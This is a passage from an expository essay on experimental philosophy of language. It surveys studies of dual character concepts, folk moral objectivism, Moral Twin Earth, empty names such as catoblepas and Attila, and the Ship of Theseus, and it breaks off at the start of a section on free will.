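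Phillips and Plunkett think the general explanation is that people use all words flexibly. People can raise or lower the standard for what counts as a table of contents depending on what they need it for, and they do the same for artists. This explains why context matters so much, but it does not by itself explain why "true artist" sounds natural and "true bus driver" does not. The results fit together most easily if words differ by degree in how readily they bring a value to mind, with "scientist" near the high end and "cashier" near the low end, in which case there would be no special class of concepts.

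These experiments, like many of those on names, collect opinions about sentences that the researchers wrote. *The internal structure of dual character concepts* (Bordonaba-Plou, 2025) instead uses a corpus, a large collection of existing texts, to study how writers use "good scientist" and "true scientist" when nobody has prompted them with "ultimately".

### Art, law and happiness

In an essay by Liao, Meskin and Knobe (2020), published in *What is Art?*, two imaginary museum visitors argue about Jeff Koons's sculpture *Michael Jackson and Bubbles*. Alfie says that it isn't art, once you think about what art really is. Betty replies that it must be, because it is in the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. Alfie knows it is there, but doesn't change his mind. The essay's explanation is that "art" has a dual character, and it compares "art" with "stroller" using the kind of test sentence from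 the 2013 experiments. *Dual Character Art Concepts* (2019), by the same researchers, reports three experiments and places "art" in a broad class with "scientist", "Christian" and "gangster".

If they are right, Betty and Alfie can both be correct. Betty's evidence about the museum settles whether the sculpture is art by the concrete criteria but is irrelevant to Alfie's claim. Philosophers who look for one definition of art that fits both speakers would then not find it in ordinary usage.

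The value need not be good, as with "gangster." Most research has used words with admirable values, but *True Traitors and False Friends* surveys negative dual character concepts, and "criminal" was already on the 2013 list.

Legal philosophers disagree about whether an evil rule can be law. Positivists say that it can, because any match between law and morality is a matter of political circumstance. Natural law theorists say that law is intrinsically moral. Both sides claim that their view matches the ordinary concept. Flanagan and Hannikainen (2020), in *The Folk Concept of Law*, tested that claim by treating "law" as a possible dual character concept. Participants tended not to regard an evil rule as law in the full sense, which counts against the positivists' claim. Flanagan and de Almeida (2024), in *Lawful, but not Really*, ran two further studies with 697 people and found that most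 of them thought law was more than a matter of political circumstance.

These results do not refute positivism. A positivist can say that an evil statute is law in the sense that matters to a judge, and that people who deny it is "really" law are condemning it. Phillips and Plunkett's objection also applies, because an evil law is a defective example of what laws are supposed to be, and people will say of almost anything defective that it isn't truly one of its kind. Testing the objection would require legal counterparts to the café and tax office scenarios, with plain sentences about the same statute in each. In one, police officers might be deciding whether to enforce the statute, and in the other, citizens might be deciding whether to obey it.

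Research on happiness has changed more in response to criticism. Psychologists generally define happiness as feeling good, seldom feeling bad and being satisfied with one's life. *True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) tested whether ordinary people also require a morally good life. The first of its five studies found that moral judgments influenced assessments of happiness, both by ordinary people and by academic researchers. The other studies found evidence against two rival explanations, a general motivational bias and a belief that the world is just. They also found that the effect did not come from participants' thinking that immoral people feel worse. The team concluded that moral value is one of the criteria for calling someone happy. Jonathan Phillips later became one of the two sceptics about dual character concepts.

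Critics re-examined the research, ran new studies and reached a different conclusion. They think that people who read about someone extremely wicked suspect a psychological disorder, and for that reason doubt that the person is happy. Another set of experiments avoided this problem by describing people who wronged outsiders with the approval of their own society. A large majority of participants thought that a person of bad character had a much less good life, but bad character had no effect on whether participants called the person happy.

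A summary published by the Cognitive Science Society supports a related explanation. It reports that Americans think happiness requires inner harmony and doubt that wicked people have it. But they accept that someone living a bad life can be at peace under some conditions, and then they call that person happy. If so, "happy" has one set of criteria, which includes more than pleasant feelings, and immorality matters only as a sign that a person doesn't meet them. The phrase "the good life" may have a moral criterion even if "happy" doesn't.

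### When the two criteria disagree

A word with two sets of criteria is like a split word, because the two sets can apply to different things. But speakers don't have to choose one set permanently, as Europeans might have had to choose between nephrite and jadeite. People can say that Greg is an artist when they fill in his tax form and that he isn't one when they discuss his paintings, and listeners will understand both remarks.

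This matters for experiments that infer what a word refers to from what people deny. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe applies the idea to a name. Phineas Gage was a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his head in 1848. Some people say that the man who recovered was not Phineas, though they know that in an obvious sense he was. They aren't confused about which man the name refers to, so their denial is poor evidence that it has stopped referring to him. "That isn't art" and "That isn't law" may likewise be criticisms of things the speaker would classify as art or law for any practical purpose.

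Answers about the value are also likely to be less determinate than answers about the concrete features. Most people can agree that Greg sells paintings, but they need not agree on what painting is for. Guo and colleagues added "man" and "woman" to the 2013 experiments and found that "a true man" and "a true woman" sounded natural, as "a true artist" did. But they also described John, a father who cries easily, earns nothing, submits to his wife and never stands up for his family. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants still rated the claim that there is a sense in which he is a man 4 points higher than the claim that ultimately he is not truly a man. For Linda, a domineering mother who works in construction and supports her family, the gap was 5.18 points out of a possible 6. Participants evidently knew the phrase "a true man" but did not use the traditional ideal to decide who is a man.

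## Do people think moral words mean the same for everyone?

People arguing about whether Greg is an artist can agree that he sells paintings, and people arguing about whether an act is wrong often agree on every fact of that kind. They may be using "wrong" for the same thing, in which case one of them is mistaken, or for different things, in which case "wrong" is a split word and both could be right.

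### Moral Twin Earth

Some philosophers hold that moral facts are natural facts and that moral words get their referents much as "water" does. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, attribute this view to Richard Boyd, David Brink and Peter Railton. On the version they criticise, "right" refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of the word. So, as *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains, if maximising happiness is what regulates our praise and blame, then "right" refers to maximising happiness.

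Since the early 1990s, Horgan and Timmons have attacked this view with a story modelled on Putnam's Twin Earth. The people of Moral Twin Earth use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to judge actions, individuals and institutions, but the property that regulates their use of "right" concerns duties rather than happiness. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth for his organs. An Earthling says this would be right, and a Twin Earthling says it would not. On the theory that Horgan and Timmons criticise, "right" refers to maximising happiness on Earth and to doing one's duty on Moral Twin Earth, so both speakers are telling the truth and don't contradict each other, just as someone in Australia who says "It's raining here" doesn't contradict someone in Boston who says "It's not raining here".

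Horgan and Timmons expect readers to reject this and say that the two speakers really disagree about the surgeon. In Putnam's story, by contrast, most philosophers think that an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who argue about whether "water" is H2O are talking past each other. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" does not get its referent the way "water" does.

Stephen Laurence, Eric Margolis and Angus Dawson argued in 1999 that the story distorts readers' judgments about what the words mean. Its wording could do this, because the narrator writes "right" for both communities' word and calls both vocabularies moral, so readers may already assume that the words mean the same when they reach the question. They also have to accept, for the sake of the story, a disputed theory of what "right" refers to on Earth. A reader who can't believe that rightness is maximising happiness may simply be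 judging that the Earthling is wrong about the surgeon.

Janice Dowell objected in 2016 that judgments about such imaginary communities are not evidence about meaning. English speakers' judgments about an English word are evidence because English speakers know how to use it. Nobody has learned the language of Moral Twin Earth, so a reader's impression that its word "right" means the same as ours does not rest on that kind of knowledge. The objection applies less to Putnam's story, because there readers judge whether their own word "water" applies to a strange liquid.

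A realist could also accept that the two speakers do not disagree, odd as that sounds. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) describes several critics who recommend this. The two communities could still be in conflict, because they would decide differently about what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes the similar point that communities whose moral words refer to different properties still face the same problem of what to do. Readers who sense a conflict between the Earthling and the Twin Earthling may be responding to this practical conflict and not to anything about the word "right".

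No published experiment appears to have tested Moral Twin Earth on people outside philosophy. Such an experiment could tell the story in several ways to test whether it misleads people. It could not answer Dowell's objection, because the participants would not know the language of Moral Twin Earth either.

### Must one of them be wrong?

Experimenters have studied simpler disputes, in which two people give opposite verdicts on the same act. They asked participants whether at least one of the two must be mistaken. Participants who say yes treat "wrong" as having the same referent for both speakers. Those who say both could be right do not treat it as having the same referent, because one act cannot both have and lack the same property.

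Participants in early studies mostly said yes. *Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) describes a study by Shaun Nichols in which one character says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and another disagrees. About 78% of participants thought one was right and the other wrong. When Wainryb and colleagues asked children about a similar disagreement, all the five- and seven-year-olds and 94% of the nine-year-olds said only one could be right.

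Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, gave 50 Princeton undergraduates 26 statements about facts, morals, social conventions and taste. The students said how strongly they agreed with each statement and whether it was true, false or an opinion. The experimenters then told them that someone else had disagreed with some of their answers, and asked whether that person was surely mistaken or whether possibly neither of them was mistaken. An answer counted as "fully objective" if the student called the statement true or false and the other person mistaken. Half of the 100 answers about moral statements were fully objective. Another 28 met only one condition, 11 met neither, and 11 could not be classified.

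Students might have chosen "opinion" only because they felt unsure, so a second experiment asked 76 students whether each statement could have a correct answer. This time 107 of 152 answers about moral statements (70%) were fully objective. On average, the students treated moral statements as about as objective as factual ones, and more objective than statements about convention or taste.

### Classmates, Mamilons and Pentars

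Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that these results depended on who was disagreeing. Suppose one person says January is a winter month and another says it is not. If both live in the United States, one must be wrong, but if one lives in Australia, both can be right. People who know this would still say that one must be wrong if an experimenter asked them only about Americans.

In one study, 223 students in New York read two stories. In one, a man kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, a man tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, one of the participant's classmates thinks the act is wrong, and someone else thinks it is permissible. For a third of the participants, the other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For another third, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior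 culture. For the rest, it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Average agreement that at least one of the two must be wrong was 5.4 out of 7 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

The difference remained when 61 students judged all three disputes side by side (5.2, 4.3 and 3.7), so they apparently did not think it inconsistent to judge them differently. Whether an American or an Algerian committed the act had no overall effect. Participants were less relativist about factual disputes. When a classmate and a Mamilon disagreed about whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter, or about whether pasta grows on trees, agreement that one must be wrong averaged 5.5, compared with 3.3 for moral disputes. In another experiment, participants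 were asked separately whether a belief was incorrect and whether the believer had no good reason for it. They distinguished the two, and on average they still rejected the claim that one of the moral beliefs must be incorrect.

These results are only a rough guide to what people would say about Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use "right" to guide and criticise conduct, as we do. The Mamilons resemble them more than the Pentars do, and the average answer about the Mamilons was close to the midpoint. A Pentar who calls stabbing "permissible" might only mean that it does not reduce the number of pentagons, so participants who said both could be right may have doubted that the Pentar was making a moral claim.

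Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, argue that people are objectivists about harmful acts they see as unjust. They changed the design, including what participants learned about the alien's capacity to understand the harmful act, and found high rates of objectivism. This suggests that some of the earlier participants were excusing an alien that had not grasped what stabbing does to a person. Those participants may have chosen "both could be correct" because the scale had no option for excusing the alien.

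### Disagreement without contradiction

Horgan and Timmons infer from the disagreement that the two speakers mean the same thing by "right". R. M. Hare had already made this kind of inference about a missionary and a cannibal who disagree about what is good, concluding that both mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell (2013) treat the inference as a common form of argument about moral language and defend other ways of understanding such disagreements.

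In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe tested the inference with the story of the stabbing. They asked some participants whether at least one speaker must be incorrect, and others whether the speakers disagree. The table gives the results of their second experiment, with 521 people, next to those of Sarkissian and colleagues.

| Who says the act was not wrong | Sarkissian and colleagues: one must be wrong | Khoo and Knobe: one must be incorrect | Khoo and Knobe: they disagree |
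|---|---|---|---|
| A fellow student | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| A member of an Amazonian tribe | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An extraterrestrial | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

*Average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.*

Participants thought that the speakers disagreed, whoever they were, but they were less and less sure that one of them must be incorrect. Another experiment, with 248 people, replaced the second question with whether it was appropriate for one speaker to reject the other's claim by saying "No", and the pattern was similar. A third experiment, with 299 people, added a dispute between a human and an extraterrestrial about Napoleon's helicopter. In that dispute, participants thought that saying "No" was appropriate and that one speaker must be incorrect.

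Khoo and Knobe explain the gap by comparing claims to proposals. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, although neither has said anything true or false. Khoo and Knobe think that someone who makes a claim is also proposing a change to what the speakers take for granted, and that two people disagree when their proposals are incompatible. Two speakers could then disagree about the stabbing even if each used "wrong" to refer to a different property. If Khoo and Knobe are right, a realist can accept that the Earthling and the Twin Earthling disagree and still hold that their words have different referents.

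But the evidence that people see such cases this way is weaker than it looks from the averages. Each participant answered only one of the two questions, so the experiments do not show that any one person thought both that the speakers disagree and that neither has to be incorrect. The average for the extraterrestrial was 3.8, 4.2 and 3.7 in the three experiments, close to the midpoint of 4, and the answers were widely spread, so many participants must still have thought that one speaker had to be incorrect.

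People can say that one of two speakers must be mistaken without thinking that both use a word to refer to the same thing. Khoo and Knobe imagine people in different places, one of whom says "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second" while the other denies it. "Here" refers to a different place for each speaker, but most people would still say that one of them must be mistaken, because they believe light travels at the same speed everywhere. Similarly, someone might think that "wrong" refers to whatever the speaker's culture forbids and still say that one of two people who disagree about whether a stabbing was wrong must be mistaken, because they believe every culture forbids it.

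### What the questions leave out

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, list ten worries about the earlier studies. Participants may have answered by judging the act itself, or by how certain they felt. They often had no way to say that moral claims are neither true nor false, or that none of them is true. A cultural relativist also had to answer like an objectivist when both parties to a disagreement came from the same culture.

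Pölzler and Wright therefore first taught participants the difference between a moral judgment and a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether they understood it. They surveyed 172 people, mostly students and online workers, and excluded 55 for careless or poor answers. The other 117 read about disputes between two people from the same culture. Those who said only one person was right then read about a dispute between people from different cultures, and sometimes a dispute between people who had received different commands from God. Participants also answered general questions about morality, such as whether it is more like science, social convention or personal taste. They gave explanations in their own words, and the survey took 45 minutes on average.

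| Answer | What "wrong" refers to on this view | General questions | Specific issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism, secular or religious | The same thing for everyone | 23% | 12% |
| Cultural relativism | Something different for each culture | 36% | 24% |
| Individual subjectivism | Something different for each person | 25% | 42% |
| Error theory | Nothing, though speakers intend to state facts | 4% | 9% |
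| Non-cognitivism | Nothing, because speakers only express attitudes | 19% | 20% |

*Shares of answers in Pölzler and Wright's study. The published figures add up to more than 100%.*

On these figures, most people treat "wrong" as a word whose referent depends on the speaker or the speaker's culture, and some treat it as an empty word. But the study's design made this result more likely. In the question about complete theories of morality, four of the six options were anti-realist, so someone choosing at random would have picked one of them 67% of the time, and 68% of participants did. In the question about disputes, three of the four options were anti-realist, and the fourth could still lead to an anti-realist classification. Pölzler and Wright reply that they removed careless participants and that, in a separate study, people mostly gave realist answers to the same kind of question about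 science. That makes random answering unlikely, but some participants were still confused. Only 35% of the students sorted all 14 practice sentences correctly on the first attempt, compared with 69% of the online workers.

A survey may also be the wrong way to find out what people are committed to. Hopster points out that when philosophers call ordinary people objectivists, they usually mean that people would hold this view on reflection, which a questionnaire may not capture. Pölzler and Wright tried to get closer to people's reflective views by teaching participants about metaethics and giving them practice questions, but the teaching may have created views that participants did not have before.

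### Which issues, and which people

Goodwin and Darley's students answered differently depending on the moral issue. In the first experiment, 54% said that a statement that racial discrimination is wrong was true, and 58% said the same about cheating on a lifeguard exam. No more than 8% said that statements in favour of abortion, assisted death or stem cell research were true. In the second experiment, 76 participants judged whether there could be a correct answer about each of eight moral statements. Of these participants, 79% said yes for discrimination and 22% for abortion, and only 9 people gave the same answer for all eight statements.

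Pölzler and Wright found much less realism, and the order of these two issues was reversed. Only 2% of their participants gave a realist answer about racial discrimination, compared with 14% about abortion. But 41% counted as cultural relativists about discrimination, which means that many participants thought that if two people from the same culture disagree about it, one of them must be wrong. Their sentence also stated that discrimination is *not* wrong, which may have made the question harder to follow. In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo also conclude that judgments vary considerably with the moral claim and with how researchers measure objectivism.

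Perceived agreement seems to matter too. Beebe reports that in a later study by Goodwin and Darley, participants treated a moral claim as more objective if they thought most people accepted it, and treated condemnations of wrongdoing as more objective than praise for good acts. So people who answer that "one of them must be wrong" may partly be expressing confidence that nearly everyone would side against the other person.

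Individuals also differ in how objective they take morality to be. Goodwin and Darley asked participants what their moral beliefs rested on, such as a divine being, the survival of society, or the idea that every good person shares them. In the first experiment, students who gave none of these three grounds averaged 1.5 on the three-point scale of objectivity, and students who gave all three averaged 2.81. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) describes two studies in which younger participants were less objectivist than older ones. Knobe writes in an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Do People Actually Believe in Objective Moral Truths?* (2010), that people who are more open to new experiences tend to give more relativist answers.

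There is less evidence about differences between countries. Sarkissian and colleagues repeated their first experiment with 151 students in Singapore. As in New York, the more alien the other person was, the less inclined students were to say that one party must be wrong. The effect was weaker in Singapore, explaining about 4% of the variation in answers, compared with 16% in New York. But each group came from philosophy courses at a single university, and in the experiments on names, two American samples differed by almost as much as an American and a Chinese one.

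## What do people say when nothing fits a word, or when two things have a claim to it?

Philosophers still dispute whether "wrong" refers to one thing, to several or to nothing, so an experimenter can't give participants the answer and then watch how they use the word. But with a name, an animal word or a boat, the experimenter can state the relevant facts in the story. If people still disagree, they disagree about the word or about what counts as the same thing.

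### Attila and the gentle nobleman

Kripke's example was the prophet Jonah. Devitt and Porot point out that if no prophet was ever inside a big fish or preached at Nineveh, a descriptivist has to conclude that Jonah did not exist. Kripke thought this did not follow, because the biblical story might be a legend about nobody or one that grew up around a real man. In the second case, he found it natural to say that Jonah existed but did none of the things in the story.

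Machery and colleagues wrote two vignettes of this kind for the students who also read the Gödel stories. In one, German pupils learn that a king called Attila drove out the Romans and founded Germany in the second century. None of this happened. The legend goes back to Raditra, a gentle nobleman who ruled a small area of what is now Poland in the fourth century. Storytellers embellished his life until nothing true remained, and his name gradually changed to "Attila". The students were asked whether a pupil who says that Attila drove out the Romans is talking about Raditra or about "a fictional person who does not really exist". In the other vignette, a kind monk near Guangzhou becomes, over several centuries of retelling, a noble outlaw called Chan Wai Man.

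The Americans chose the real man in 61% of their answers and the Hong Kong students in 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Later, neither the meta-analysis nor the large study of Mandarin speakers found a robust cultural difference outside the Gödel story.

The two groups had similar averages, but the Americans answered more consistently across the two stories. As with the Gödel scores, only one set of individual scores fits each group's published figures. Of the 31 Americans, 18 chose the real man in both stories, 11 chose the fictional person in both, and only 2 gave one answer of each kind. If their answers to the two stories had been independent, about 15 would have given one of each. In Hong Kong, where the published test implies that one student's answers were missing, 20 chose the real man both times, 7 chose the fictional person both times, and 13, about a third,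 gave one of each.

Machery and colleagues suggested two reasons why the cultures did not differ. The stories may have been too long and complicated to give clear results, or both groups may have thought it uncharitable to say that a speaker is talking about nobody. The first reason doesn't fit the Americans well, because confused people should have switched answers more often. The second doesn't explain why 11 Americans chose the fictional person twice.

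The answers are also a poor guide to theories of reference. A causal theorist could choose the fictional person by arguing that at some point the storytellers stopped talking about Raditra and began talking about an invented hero whose name came from his. The name "Attila" is a further complication because many readers will have heard of the real king of the Huns. By contrast, everyone who gave a clear written answer about Ambiorix, whose friends had made up his exploits, treated him as real. People may be more willing to say a story is about a real man when others lied about him than when his name and life story both changed over centuries.

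### The beast with the deadly gaze

Participants in a study by Nichols and colleagues read about the catoblepas, a mythical beast with a head like a bull's, scales on its back and a gaze that killed anyone who met it. According to the story, researchers think the descriptions came from encounters with wildebeest. Nothing fits the description, so a descriptivist should say that the catoblepas doesn't exist. A causal theorist can say that it does, because the word has always referred to wildebeest, which early writers described badly.

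Hansen describes four experiments with this story. In the first, participants read a passage about triceratops and then said whether catoblepas are more like rabbits, which really exist, or goblins, which don't. Those who read a neutral passage tended to give the descriptivist answer, that catoblepas did not exist. Others read that early scientists had been wrong about triceratops in many ways, for example by taking it for a bison, but the passage implied that the scientists had been talking about the same animal all along. These participants gave the descriptivist answer significantly less often.

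This fits the ambiguity view, according to which a word has two meanings and the setting determines which one applies. But the second passage also showed participants a writer who kept using an animal's name after scientists had discarded most of their beliefs about the animal. People with no settled meaning for "catoblepas" might well follow that example.

In the second experiment, participants agreed more with "'Catoblepas' refers to wildebeests" than with "Catoblepas exist", even though wildebeests exist. In the third, they tended to agree that catoblepas are wildebeests but to disagree that wildebeests are catoblepas. They also agreed more that catoblepas are wildebeests than that catoblepas exist, even when they saw the two sentences side by side. In the fourth, which put more emphasis on the word's origin, average agreement that catoblepas are wildebeests was now above the midpoint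 of the scale, but the same people still tended to deny that catoblepas exist.

Nichols and colleagues explain these answers by what each sentence presupposes. "Catoblepas are wildebeests" presupposes that there are catoblepas, so a cooperative reader adopts the causal-historical meaning, which makes the presupposition true. "Catoblepas exist" asserts their existence instead of presupposing it, so the reader is free to use the descriptive meaning.

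Some of the answers have simpler explanations. Hansen notes that a reader could take "'Catoblepas' refers to wildebeests" to mean that the myth began with sightings of wildebeest, and could accept this while denying that catoblepas exist. "Catoblepas are wildebeests" also need not imply that wildebeests are catoblepas, just as "dogs are animals" does not imply that all animals are dogs. *Fake gnus!* denies that these experiments provide any support for the ambiguity view, and adds that the standard objections to descriptivism count equally against a theory on which descriptivism is sometimes true.

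### Asking people to write the textbook

Michael Devitt and Brian Porter suspected that the questions were the problem. In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, they set out to observe how people use "catoblepas", and expected the results to support Kripke and Putnam.

Devitt and Porter first changed the vignette, because pilot participants had seemed to treat the catoblepas as a myth loosely based on wildebeest. They removed the deadly gaze and called the medieval writers early biologists. In the new version, these biologists observed wildebeest directly, and the story explained each of their mistakes. For instance, they took the rough mane for scales and thought the animal's breath was poisonous because it ate poisonous plants. The story also stated that wildebeest still live in Africa, because some pilot participants seemed not to know this. As in the Tsu Ch'ung Chih story,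 the word appeared only as the name the biologists gave the animal.

Devitt and Porter then asked 80 people online what textbooks on the history of science should say about catoblepas. Thirty answers treated catoblepas as real ("They should say that Catoblepas are wildebeests and they still roam Africa"), and 23 treated them as nonexistent ("Catoblepas never existed"). The researchers discarded the other 27 as unclear, including one that said catoblepas were wildebeest "so there is no such thing". Among the clear answers, 57% treated catoblepas as real, which is not significantly different from half. A graduate student who sorted the answers separately got 46.5%. The two sortings differed only over which answers to discard, and never put the same answer in opposite groups.

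Next they asked each of 78 new participants to judge whether one statement was true. Of the 38 who read "Catoblepas were real animals that were falsely described in the Middle Ages", 89% called it true. Of the 40 who read "Catoblepas did not really exist", 83% called it true. Average confidence was about 8.3 out of 10 in both groups.

To find out whether the same people would accept both statements, Devitt and Porter showed 62 new participants one statement and then the other, half in each order. Another 40 saw the statements together and could select either or both.

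| How participants saw the statements | Real animals, falsely described | Did not really exist | Accepted both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One statement only | 89% | 83% | not tested |
| One after the other, "real animals" first | 90% | 48% | 39% |
| One after the other, "did not really exist" first | 77% | 77% | 58% |
| Both together | 60% | 45% | 5% |

*Share of participants who accepted each statement about catoblepas. The wording of the "real animals" statement differed slightly when participants saw both together.*

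Half of the 62 participants who saw the two statements one after the other contradicted themselves, including one who rejected both. People's tendency to agree with whatever statement an experimenter shows them can't fully explain this, because most of Devitt and Porot's participants rejected the same statement about Ambiorix.

Some of the contradictions may not be real. One participant explained, consistently, that "the creature as described did not exist, but was an actual animal". The word "really" may have encouraged this reading, since "not really" can mean that a thing doesn't live up to its description, even if the thing exists. Others wrote that biologists had given wildebeest the wrong name or had mistaken one animal for another, which is harder to make consistent. None of the explanations suggests that the participant had noticed two meanings of "catoblepas".

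### No referent, or a bad test?

One explanation is that nothing settles what "catoblepas" refers to. On a hybrid view, a word's description and causal history normally pick out the same animals. When they don't, as here, there may be no fact about what the word refers to, and people answer in whichever way the wording of the sentence suggests. Nichols and colleagues similarly say that it can be indeterminate which of the word's two meanings is being used.

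Devitt and Porter argue instead that the test is at fault. Participants had met "catoblepas" only a minute earlier, so the word had no meaning in their language for an experiment to reveal. They could only guess what the experimenter meant by it, and they chose whichever meaning made the statement true. The participants' high confidence is hard to explain on the ambiguity and hybrid views, because someone choosing between two meanings, or two criteria, should have felt some doubt.

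Novelty can't be enough to produce contradictions. "Ambiorix" and "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" were presumably new to most of Devitt and Porot's American participants, who nevertheless used both names consistently with the causal-historical theory. Devitt and Porter think that a listener can take over a word's referent from the speaker, and that this is easiest to see with names. With an animal word, what the listener takes over depends on how people introduced the word. Biologists use "echidna" for a particular kind of animal, whatever its nature turns out to be, and "predator" for anything that preys on others. The vignette doesn't indicate whether "catoblepas" is like "echidna" or like "predator".

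So the two explanations overlap. If the story leaves open how the biologists used their word, participants who disagree about it aren't missing an answer. But the explanations make different predictions about a word people have used all their lives. Suppose historians showed that the unicorn legend began with travellers who had seen a rhinoceros. If participants struggle because nothing fits the description, English speakers should split over whether unicorns exist, and contradict themselves. If participants struggle because "catoblepas" is new to them, English speakers should mostly agree about unicorns and stick to their answers.

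None of these studies included that experiment, but existing results with familiar words tend to support the second explanation where contradictions are concerned. Devitt and Porter point out that no participants contradicted themselves in the experiments by Haukioja, Nyqvist and Jylkkä, which used words such as "water" and "tiger". The London students who read about robot cats sometimes contradicted themselves, but their story was much stranger.

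Devitt and Porter had hoped to show that a single theory was right, but the even split in the written answers led them to think that different natural kind words work in different ways. A word that scientists introduce to explain things, such as "echidna", refers causally. Everyday words such as "salmon" and "water" also serve practical purposes, so descriptions probably help to fix what they refer to. On this view, whether people preserve or eliminate a kind should depend on what they have been using its name for, and an experiment with one invented or forgotten animal can't show what they will do with other words.

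### Two boats called Drifter

The name "Ship of Theseus" has two candidates for its referent, whereas an empty word has none. The Greek biographer Plutarch wrote that the Athenians replaced the ship's planks one by one, and Thomas Hobbes added that someone might have kept the old planks and put them back together. The repaired ship and the reassembled one would then both have a claim to be the original, but they can't both be it.

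Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020), in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, told this as a story about a rowboat. John built a boat thirty years ago and named it "Drifter". He has since replaced every plank and stored the old ones, and last month he used the old planks to build a second boat to the original plan. He has promised to lend Drifter to Suzy and Andy. Suzy thinks Drifter is the boat John repaired, and Andy thinks it is the boat made of the old planks. Participants said whom they agreed with and how certain they were.

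The team translated the story into 17 languages and collected answers from 2,722 people in 22 locations. They analysed the answers of the 2,426 who had understood which boat contained the old planks. Overall, 64% sided with Suzy. The share was 82% in Italy and 50% in Mongolia, and in Spain, Britain and Indonesia it was not significantly different from half. Among 56 members of the indigenous Nasa people of Colombia, 71% chose the old planks. So did 63% of 38 Bedouin in Israel, though that sample was too small to rule out chance. Rose and colleagues connect these two results with earlier research in which speakers of Yucatec Maya sorted objects by material and English speakers sorted them by shape. Two small samples are weak evidence of a general difference between traditional and industrial societies.

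People who chose either answer were 79% certain of it on average. The team also gave a short test meant to measure how readily people check a tempting first answer. Those who scored highest were more evenly divided, with 58% choosing the repaired boat, compared with 76% of those who scored lowest.

Rose and colleagues conclude that people's concept of persistence has two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and that people in different places weight them differently. They think this makes the story a genuine puzzle, though one that most people can answer in a way that satisfies them.

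The story tests theories of reference less directly than the Gödel and catoblepas stories do. A causal theorist will say that "Drifter" refers to the boat John named thirty years ago, and a descriptivist might say that it refers to the first boat John built. Neither answer settles which boat that is, so Suzy and Andy can agree completely about how names work and still disagree about which boat it is. "Jade" is different, because people can apply it to both minerals without claiming that the two are the same.

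### Both at once

Marta Campdelacreu and colleagues, in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020), object that these data don't bear on whether the story is a genuine puzzle. The data show that some people favour one boat and some the other, but a puzzle requires the same person to feel drawn to both answers. Rose and colleagues gave their participants no way to say so.

In *Two Ships of Theseus*, Dranseika added the options "both" and "neither" in five studies, each with at least about a hundred English speakers from Britain and the United States. In three versions of the question, participants could say that there is a sense in which each boat is Drifter, that they felt inclined to say each boat is Drifter, or that it made sense to say so. Between 44% and 71% chose both boats, and between 3% and 7% chose neither. One participant wrote, "I just feel they both are." Another, who chose the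 boat made of the old planks, compared the repaired boat to a pop group that is "simply a covers band" because it has no original members left.

When Dranseika then made everyone pick one boat, the answers depended on the story. When Suzy and Andy wanted Drifter for an outing, 66% chose the repaired boat. When they wanted it for a maritime museum exhibition, the split was exactly even. In a shorter story about a ship called Theseus, 68% chose the old parts.

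Some people may choose an option that endorses both sides because they want to be fair to Suzy and Andy. But Dranseika also looked at an earlier experiment by Marchak and Hall, which had no such option and asked 52 people to rate separately whether each ship was the original. There, 42% still agreed both that the ship made of old planks was the original and that the ship made of new planks was.

People agree about the boat, the catoblepas and the Jonah stories at almost the same rate, close to the 50% expected if they answered by tossing a coin. Two people picked at random would agree about which boat is Drifter 54% of the time, two Americans would agree about a Jonah story 53% of the time, and two people who gave clear written answers about the catoblepas would agree 51% of the time.

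The cases differ in how one person comes to accept both answers. With the boat, people knowingly accept both claims and can often explain the sense in which each is right. With the catoblepas, half the participants accepted both statements when they read them one after the other, but only 2 of 40 selected both when the statements were side by side. Hansen reports that in Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja's study of invented kinds, 17% chose "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no" when they had the option. This suggests that people recognise two things with a claim to the name "Drifter", while many hadn't made up their minds about "catoblepas".

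The comparison may understate how willing people are to accept both statements about the catoblepas. Devitt and Porter asked participants which statement was true, so many may have assumed that they had to choose one. Their statements also flatly contradicted each other, while Dranseika's options were worded in terms of senses and inclinations, which are easier to accept together. For a better comparison, researchers could ask people whether there is a sense in which catoblepas existed and a sense in which they did not, and whether they would say plainly of each boat in turn, "This is Drifter."

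## If every choice were determined, would people say that free will does not exist?

The catoblepas experimenters could tell participants that no animal ever killed with its gaze. But nobody knows whether people make undetermined choices, so researchers studying "free will" ask participants to suppose that every choice is determined.

Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists think people could have free will and be morally responsible for their actions even if determinism were true, while incompatibilists think they could not.

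According to *Forget the Folk*, virtually everyone accepts that people can act on the basis of rational deliberation, and compatibilists and incompatibilists disagree about whether this ability deserves the name "free will". If determinism turned out to be true, the phrase would still have a referent if ordinary speakers use it as compatibilists do, but if they use it as incompatibilists do, it would be empty and they would have to either eliminate free will or preserve it. Experimenters have mostly studied which of these uses is the ordinary one, and they know much less about what people would do if the phrase were empty.

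### Jeremy, Fred and Bill

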